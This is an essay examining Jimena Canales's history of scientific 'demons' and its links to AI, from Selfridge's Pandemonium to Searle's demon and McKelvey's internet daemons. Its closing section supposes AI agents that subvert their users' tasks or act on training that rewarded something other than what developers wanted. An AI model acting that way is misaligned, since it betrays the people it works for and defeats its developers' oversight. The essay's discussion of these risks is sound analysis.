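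Adjusting weights does not help if the computational demons measure the wrong things, so Selfridge also wanted to replace the less useful ones. He proposed judging each by the total size of the weights the cognitive demons gave it. In the adjusted example, ignoring plus and minus signs, the weights add up to 4 for the vertical-stroke demon, 3 for the slanted-stroke demon and 2 for the horizontal-stroke demon. The horizontal-stroke demon would rightly be replaced first, because it adds the same amount to both totals. New demons would come from altering successful ones or combining two of them.

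The trial task, much smaller than taking dictation, was to tell dots from dashes in hand-keyed Morse code. In principle a dash lasts three times as long as a dot, but operators differ in speed and rhythm, and a hurried operator's dash may be no longer than a slow operator's dot. A fixed cut-off therefore fails, and a program does better if it weighs several clues, such as how a mark compares with its neighbors. The task suited Pandemonium because it had only two possible answers and no simple rule for choosing between them.

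### Milton or Maxwell?

Selfridge took the name Pandemonium from John Milton. In Husbands's *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, the interviewer suggests *Paradise Lost* (1667) as the source. Selfridge replies "That's right" and explains that the word came from the Greek for all the demons. In the poem, Pandemonium is the palace that the fallen angels build in hell. Selfridge's demons all shout at once, so they fit that setting better than Maxwell's box, where a single being works in silence.

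Selfridge may well have known about Maxwell's demon too. He was a graduate student under Wiener at MIT and spent part of the summer of 1948 with him in Mexico City. *Cybernetics*, which has a passage on metastable demons, came out that year. But this doesn't show that Selfridge borrowed from the demon, and in the interview he traced his ideas to other people. He credited Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts with the first attempts at a theory of cognition. He also described regular discussions with his former roommate Jerome Lettvin, who was studying how frogs see.

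Lettvin and his colleagues found that the frog's eye contains cells that respond to particular features, including small moving objects such as insects, rather than just sending the brain a picture made of dots. Selfridge's computational demons do a similar job, and he and Lettvin's group acknowledged each other in their papers, which is good evidence of influence between Pandemonium and the study of the nervous system. The link between Pandemonium and Maxwell's demon is only a fairly loose analogy, since the computational demons measure things but do not control a door or anything like it.

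### Was Pandemonium the first?

McCulloch and Pitts published a mathematical model of a neural network, a system of simple connected units loosely modeled on nerve cells, in 1943, before Selfridge's Pandemonium. Each of their artificial neurons is either on or off, and it switches on when enough of its inputs are on. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if both must be on, or "or" if one is enough. Neurons of this kind can be connected to perform complicated logical operations. Canales has called Pandemonium the "very first architecture" and a foundation of early neural networks, but Selfridge himself dated the start of this work to McCulloch and Pitts's paper.

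The McCulloch-Pitts network did not learn, but Pandemonium was not clearly the first design that did. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had described his perceptron by 1958, and he spoke at the same symposium in Teddington, England, where Selfridge presented Pandemonium. A perceptron also multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. When it gives a wrong answer, a rule changes the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error, whereas Pandemonium's hill climbing tries a change and checks whether it helps. The two designs appeared at about the same time, and the perceptron is closer to later networks.

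The claim that Pandemonium was a foundation is more reasonable. Mind Hacks' *pandemoniums friendly demons* (2021) credits it with inspiring research on neural networks. Psychology students also came to know it through Leanne Hinton's drawings of the demons in a 1977 textbook. Husbands told Selfridge that the paper had brought together parallel processing, feature detectors and adaptive networks with several layers, all of which became important in later work. Selfridge himself called the idea very powerful and said that people liked it, "but nobody uses it". This suggests that Pandemonium influenced later research more as a way of thinking about recognition than as a design that engineers copied. It is an ancestor of AI, but it does not connect AI to Maxwell.

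### Demons that read stories

In 1972 Eugene Charniak, a doctoral student at MIT, used demons to model how a reader understands a children's story. The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* lists the understanding of meaning in "natural language narrative" among its topics, and children's stories show why this is hard. Suppose a girl wants to buy a present for a friend. She shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. A child reading this knows at once, without being told, that she has no money.

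Charniak stored such knowledge in small routines, called demons, that each wait for a particular fact. In a simplified version, the words "piggy bank" activate several demons. One waits for a sentence in which somebody shakes the bank and hears nothing, then adds to the program's record of the story that the bank is empty. Another demon, activated by the girl's wish to buy a present, can then use this fact to conclude that she has a problem. The drawback is that every topic in a story activates more demons, most of which will wait for sentences that never appear.

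These demons work much more like the mail daemon than like Selfridge's. Each one stays idle until something in the story meets its condition, whereas Selfridge's compete to be loudest. By 1972 programmers at MIT had been using the word in this sense for about a decade, so Charniak did not need to take it from physics. His demons resemble Maxwell's in that they watch for something and then act, but that is an analogy, and it applies to any program that waits for an event.

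### Slaves, servants and secretaries

Canales and Krajewski also include the daemon in their history of servants and the machines that replaced them. One of their examples is OLIVER, an imaginary program that J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor described in an article about computer networks. An OLIVER, or "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", would handle small matters for its owner and protect the owner from interruptions. Licklider and Taylor expected readers to object that this was just a secretary, and replied that secretaries would have OLIVERs too.

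Canales and Krajewski date this article to 1960 and place Licklider and Taylor at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which opened in 1970. The article appeared in 1968, as McKelvey notes in *IMPs, OLIVERs, and Gateways*, a chapter of *Internet Daemons*. The mistake may come from Licklider's better-known paper on "man-computer symbiosis", which does date from 1960. The date matters here because 1960 would put OLIVER before the publication of Pandemonium's first successors and before the daemons of CTSS, when in fact Licklider and Taylor were writing several years after MIT's programmers had adopted the word "daemon".

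Licklider and Taylor also chose the name OLIVER to honor Oliver Selfridge, whom they called the "originator of the concept". They were acknowledging his influence as well as using his name, but there is no sign of Maxwell in that acknowledgment.

In a 1979 lecture, "From Computing Slave to Knowledgeable Servant", the British computer engineer Gordon Scarrott distinguished more sharply between a slave and a servant. He argued that the first computer designers had set out to build a slave, which simply obeys instructions. In his view, a good servant understands the master well enough to respond constructively even to incomplete or contradictory instructions, and uses initiative to meet or even anticipate the master's wishes.

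By this standard the mail daemon is a slave, although it works without supervision. It returns Ann's message because of one wrong letter, when a good servant would have guessed whom she meant. An OLIVER would have to be a servant, since nobody could list in advance every small matter its owner would want handled. Running in the background and using initiative are therefore separate abilities, and "daemon" refers only to the first.

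Canales and Krajewski go straight from Scarrott's lecture to the use of "daemon" for background tasks, but the passages they quote from him don't mention demons. Scarrott's subject was how much a machine should understand about the person it works for. Like his servant, Maxwell's demon makes its own decision about each molecule, but it follows a fixed rule and never has to work out what anybody wants.

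## What does Canales think this history tells us about AI?

Canales says less about AI than the opening question of *Bedeviled* might suggest. In *Maxwell's Demon*, a short essay for the website Edge, Canales (2017) mentions it in one sentence, as "another technology with a connection to Maxwell's being", and does not explain the connection. Her other remarks come mainly from a 2022 lecture for Columbia University, the Big Think video and her 2023 essay on Laplace's demon. In these she treats AI as one case of a general pattern in how science produces technology. She does not forecast how dangerous AI will be or propose a policy for it. A later interview, The Institute of Art and Ideas' *On scientists and their demons* (2024), is about discovery, invention and creativity, and the Institute's description of it does not mention AI.

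### Imagination inside science

Her most general conclusion is that scientists first imagine a being and people then try to build it. She contrasts this with the astronomer Carl Sagan's view of science as a way of getting rid of false beliefs. Someone who suspects there is a demon in the house, for example, can spread flour on the floor and look for footprints. Simon Panfilio, a student reporter who covered the Columbia lecture, quotes her as saying that Sagan was right about one aspect of science, but that removing false beliefs "pales in comparison" with the way motors, computers and nuclear bombs have changed the world.

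Canales sees imagination as part of scientific work. A review of *Bedeviled* by Heiblum Robles (2021), *El despertar de la razón produce monstruos* ("The awakening of reason produces monsters"), quotes a note in which she complains that other scholars usually treat imagination as something that comes before research, or that belongs to science fiction, with engineers catching up decades later. She looks for it in the research itself. For AI, this would mean reading technical papers such as Selfridge's for what their authors imagined, as well as reading novels about robots.

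The examples in her Edge essay vary in strength. One is a refrigerator that Szilard and Albert Einstein patented, which she says would "momentarily and locally reverse entropy". Any kitchen refrigerator does that when it uses electricity to cool its contents and warms the room, so this is weak evidence that the demon inspired the design. Molecular motors are a better example. In 2007 the journal *Nature* described some of the first successful ones under the title "A Demon of a Device", so people were at least making the comparison at the time. She names no such paper or device for AI.

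### Summoning the demon

At Columbia, Canales asked whether all technologies share some basic characteristic, and answered that people tend to call new ones demonic. The Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle wrote of "the steam demon" that drove the Industrial Revolution, and others have called the atomic bomb a demon of technology. Her example for AI was Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that with artificial intelligence we are "summoning the demon".

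Speaking at MIT, Musk compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. According to *Living with our daemons*, an essay published by the National Gallery of Victoria, the technology press responded with "derision, scolding and anxiety". But comparisons like Musk's are common in writing about AI. Chess mentions in *A Demon in a Box?* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared creating AI to creating a genie, which makes it important to get one's commands right. Researchers have also told such stories about their own field. At an AI conference in 1977, a group that included Selfridge and Marvin Minsky began its history with the mechanical helpers of the Greek god Hephaestus and the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

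Musk's demon has little to do with Maxwell's. It comes from stories about sorcerers and is frightening because it disobeys the person who summoned it, whereas Maxwell's demon threatens only a law of physics. Canales used both senses of "demon" in her lecture, but Musk's remark is evidence only for the older, religious one.

In the Big Think video, Canales thinks this history can help us separate what deserves fear in AI from what belongs to an old tradition of trying to build such things. That is a sensible aim, but she gives no method, and the age of a fear doesn't tell us whether it is justified. People have long told stories about genies that grant exactly what someone asked for, with terrible results. Lovelace had a similar worry when she wrote that the cards might give Babbage's engine wrong orders. Programmers still face this problem when they make a mistake in an instruction. People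 who called the atomic bomb a demon were also right to fear it. To judge a particular fear about AI, we would need to know how the systems behave and what people let them do.

Her claim about technology in general is also hard to refute. Thousands of people write about any invention that changes the world, so it would be surprising if none of them called it demonic. In Panfilio's account, the pattern applies only to really new kinds of technology, not to improvements on old ones. That makes the claim even harder to test, because if nobody had called some invention a demon, one could reply that it wasn't new enough.

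Crease describes a parody of this sort of explanation from a 1946 book by the psychologist Wendell Johnson. Johnson invented the "plogglies", little people who live underground and come up at night to grind our pencils to shavings. They explain why we can never find a pencil and why the sharpener is always full, but nobody can predict when or where they will strike next. To test Canales's claim properly, someone would have to choose a list of inventions in advance, including ordinary ones like the refrigerator, and count how often people called each one demonic, miraculous or merely useful.

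The best reply is that a historian doesn't need a law without exceptions. If people have often invoked demons when a machine frightened them, that is worth knowing when someone does it again. But this weaker claim doesn't answer Canales's question about what all technologies have in common, because only some technologies provoke that reaction.

### When should the ethical debate begin?

Canales also told her Columbia audience that people start to discuss the ethics of a technology too late. Once it arrives, most of the questions are about whether to use it, and she called these "pretty much meaningless because the technology is there". She wants people to think about the ethics while scientists are still imagining what they might build.

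This seems to conflict with another remark in the same lecture, that "nobody knows where technology will go". If nobody knows, it is hard to see what an early debate would be about. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but we can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time we can, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

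Her history offers a partial solution, because scientists often write down what they hope to build long before they can build it. Nobody in 1959 could have predicted how Selfridge's dictation typewriter would work or who would sell it, but a reader of his paper could have asked what would happen to typists. An early debate can therefore start from what researchers say they want, though it would still miss uses that nobody has imagined.

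"Too late" is an exaggeration, because late rules can still work. Countries banned leaded petrol after drivers had been using it for decades. But the harm done in the meantime is a good reason to start earlier.

### Do we serve Laplace's demon?

In her 2023 essay, Canales writes that Laplace's demon now lives among us in the form of calculators and computers, though not quite as Laplace imagined it. She adds that we all help its cause when we use these technologies, act predictably, follow a plan, repeat a custom or enter an appointment in a calendar.

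This makes sense as a remark about data. A supermarket can plan better for a customer who comes every Saturday than for one who comes at random, and a program can use a private intention once someone enters it in an online calendar. But Laplace's intelligence would not need our help, since it could predict the erratic customer's next visit just as easily.

Determinism, which means that the present state of the world fixes the future, is different from predictability, which means that somebody can work out what will happen. A tossed coin may follow fixed laws without anyone being able to predict how it will land, and a friend who always keeps promises is predictable even though nothing forces them to be. Heiblum Robles credits the philosopher Samuel Alexander with pointing out in 1920 that Laplace's demon confuses the two, and regrets that Canales leaves Alexander out.

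The philosopher Ernst Cassirer, whom Canales cites, raised another difficulty. If the demon learns the state of the universe by measuring it, as we do, its instruments will introduce errors. If it knows the present without measuring, it could presumably know the future the same way and wouldn't need to calculate. Computers have the first problem, because they depend on measurements that somebody has to make.

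Programs that predict what people will do mostly look for patterns in large amounts of data and give an answer that is probably right. Laplace's own work with probability is a much closer ancestor of these programs than his demon, which has no need for probability. Canales mentions in the same essay that Laplace studied human behavior statistically and in the aggregate, and she credits him with founding "social physics".

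### Searle's demon

One demon in Canales's history, "Searle's demon," concerns AI directly. In the Big Think video, she describes it as a being that sits between neurons and does their work. It is named after the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 published an argument against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind.

Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer also handles symbols by rule, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

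The demon between the neurons comes from the philosopher John Haugeland's reply to Searle, published with the article. Haugeland imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals to one another chemically. A tiny, very fast demon takes over. Whenever one neuron fires, the demon stimulates the next ones just as the chemicals would have, so she goes on talking as before. If she still understands what she says, it seems the chemicals didn't matter, as long as something passed on the signals in the right pattern. Perhaps a machine could then do the same for the rest of the brain.

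Searle agreed that the woman would still understand, because her neurons still had the power to produce a mind and only needed some help from the demon. He thought that a demon that reproduces what causes understanding in the brain will also reproduce the understanding, but that somebody who follows a written description of those causes will not. The two philosophers therefore disagreed about what a machine would have to copy. A computer might have a mind if copying the pattern of signals is enough. If a mind requires some physical power of living tissue, a program alone would not be enough, although Searle allowed that an artificial device with the same power might be.

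The description in the video thus attaches Searle's name to a demon that his opponent used against him. *Bedeviled* seems more accurate. Heiblum Robles identifies the book's Searle's demon with the Chinese room, and Stuart lists Searle's and Haugeland's demons separately. The book also covers the "S-demon" and "H-demon", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later used to attack Searle's argument. All of these demons are of the kind Crease calls "instructional". None was a plan for a machine, but theorists learn something by working out how much the demon could do.

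### Who did what?

Stuart asks what unifies the demons, and he also objects that Canales writes about them as if they could act. He reports that in the book, Compton's demon caused the physicist Arthur Compton to pursue eugenics, and Laplace's demon "suffered" because of the atomic bombs. Stuart rather likes this style because scientists talk the same way, but he thinks it hides how much of the talk is a joke. He also warns that the demons' "actions" can overshadow those of the scientists.

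This is a serious problem for the history of AI. In her Edge essay, Canales writes that Laplace's demon "has inspired advances in supercomputing and Big Data". A reader cannot check this without knowing which engineer had the demon in mind and what that engineer did differently because of it. The sentence about Compton has the same fault, because it cites the demon instead of giving his reasons.

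Heiblum Robles complains that Canales offers invocations and exorcisms but no dissections. The book covers more than thirty demons, which he considers too few for a complete catalog and too many for its argument. He still prefers it to Weinert's, in which the word "technology" never appears. He also asks whether any imagined being was first called a "demon" and later lost the name. A search for the word would miss such beings, just as it misses Laplace's own text.

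A new name doesn't prove that two ideas are unconnected, just as a shared name doesn't prove descent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that in 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for a summer project that would appeal to a funding agency, and chose "artificial intelligence" partly to distance themselves from Wiener's cybernetics. This counts against a simple line of descent from Wiener to AI. But their wish for distance suggests that the project was close to cybernetics, and Shannon was one of its proposers.

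### Who controls the daemons?

Fenwick McKelvey's *Internet Daemons* (2018) also starts from Maxwell's demon but soon turns to who controls the programs, a question Canales hardly asks. The daemons he describes run on the equipment that carries internet traffic. They inspect packets, the small pieces into which computers divide messages, and send some on first while holding others back. McKelvey calls this "flow control".

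Suppose one household is making a video call while its neighbors share large files over the same cable. A daemon that recognizes file sharing can slow it down to keep the call clear, though neither the caller nor the neighbors had any say in the rule. In the book's conclusion, McKelvey quotes a sales video from Allot Communications, which supplies such equipment to internet providers. The video describes unmanaged traffic as "chaotic" and recommends sorting customers into basic, advanced and premium tiers. McKelvey objects that companies treat the best use of a network as a matter for engineers and economists, when it also affects culture and politics. He writes that daemons have become more capable, but "they have not become more governable".

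McKelvey expects purists to object that a daemon is only a program on an operating system. He replies that operating systems now extend across many devices and companies, so "daemon" should have a broader meaning too. This is debatable, but his main argument doesn't depend on it, because internet providers have the power to slow down some of their customers whether or not Maxwell had anything to do with the software.

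His approach would also make Canales's call for an earlier ethical debate more practical, because it adds to her question about what scientists are imagining. He also asks who decides what the system should aim for and how anyone would notice if it did something else. Chess similarly argues that talk of AI as a demon in a box should not distract us from the power of the companies that build it.

### Are AI agents daemons?

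The AI agents of 2026 are programs, mostly built on language models, that choose their own steps toward a goal someone has given them. They resemble background servants in some ways. They do tedious work out of sight, often while their users do something else, and the summary of Canales and Krajewski's article notes that servants sometimes subvert their masters' tasks. But the comparison doesn't explain how an agent comes to behave as it does. When a mail daemon returns a message, a programmer can point to the rule responsible. An agent might instead look up the correct address and send the message again, as Scarrott's good servant would. If it picks the wrong person, there may be no such rule, because the choice depends on a huge number of numerical weights adjusted in training. Engineers have to test the agent in many situations and try to work out what it has learned. Selfridge's Pandemonium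 is a better comparison, since its weights also came from trial and error, though on a tiny scale. The comparison with human servants is also limited because a servant who subverts an order usually has a reason, such as resentment or low pay, while an agent may go wrong simply because its training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers wanted.
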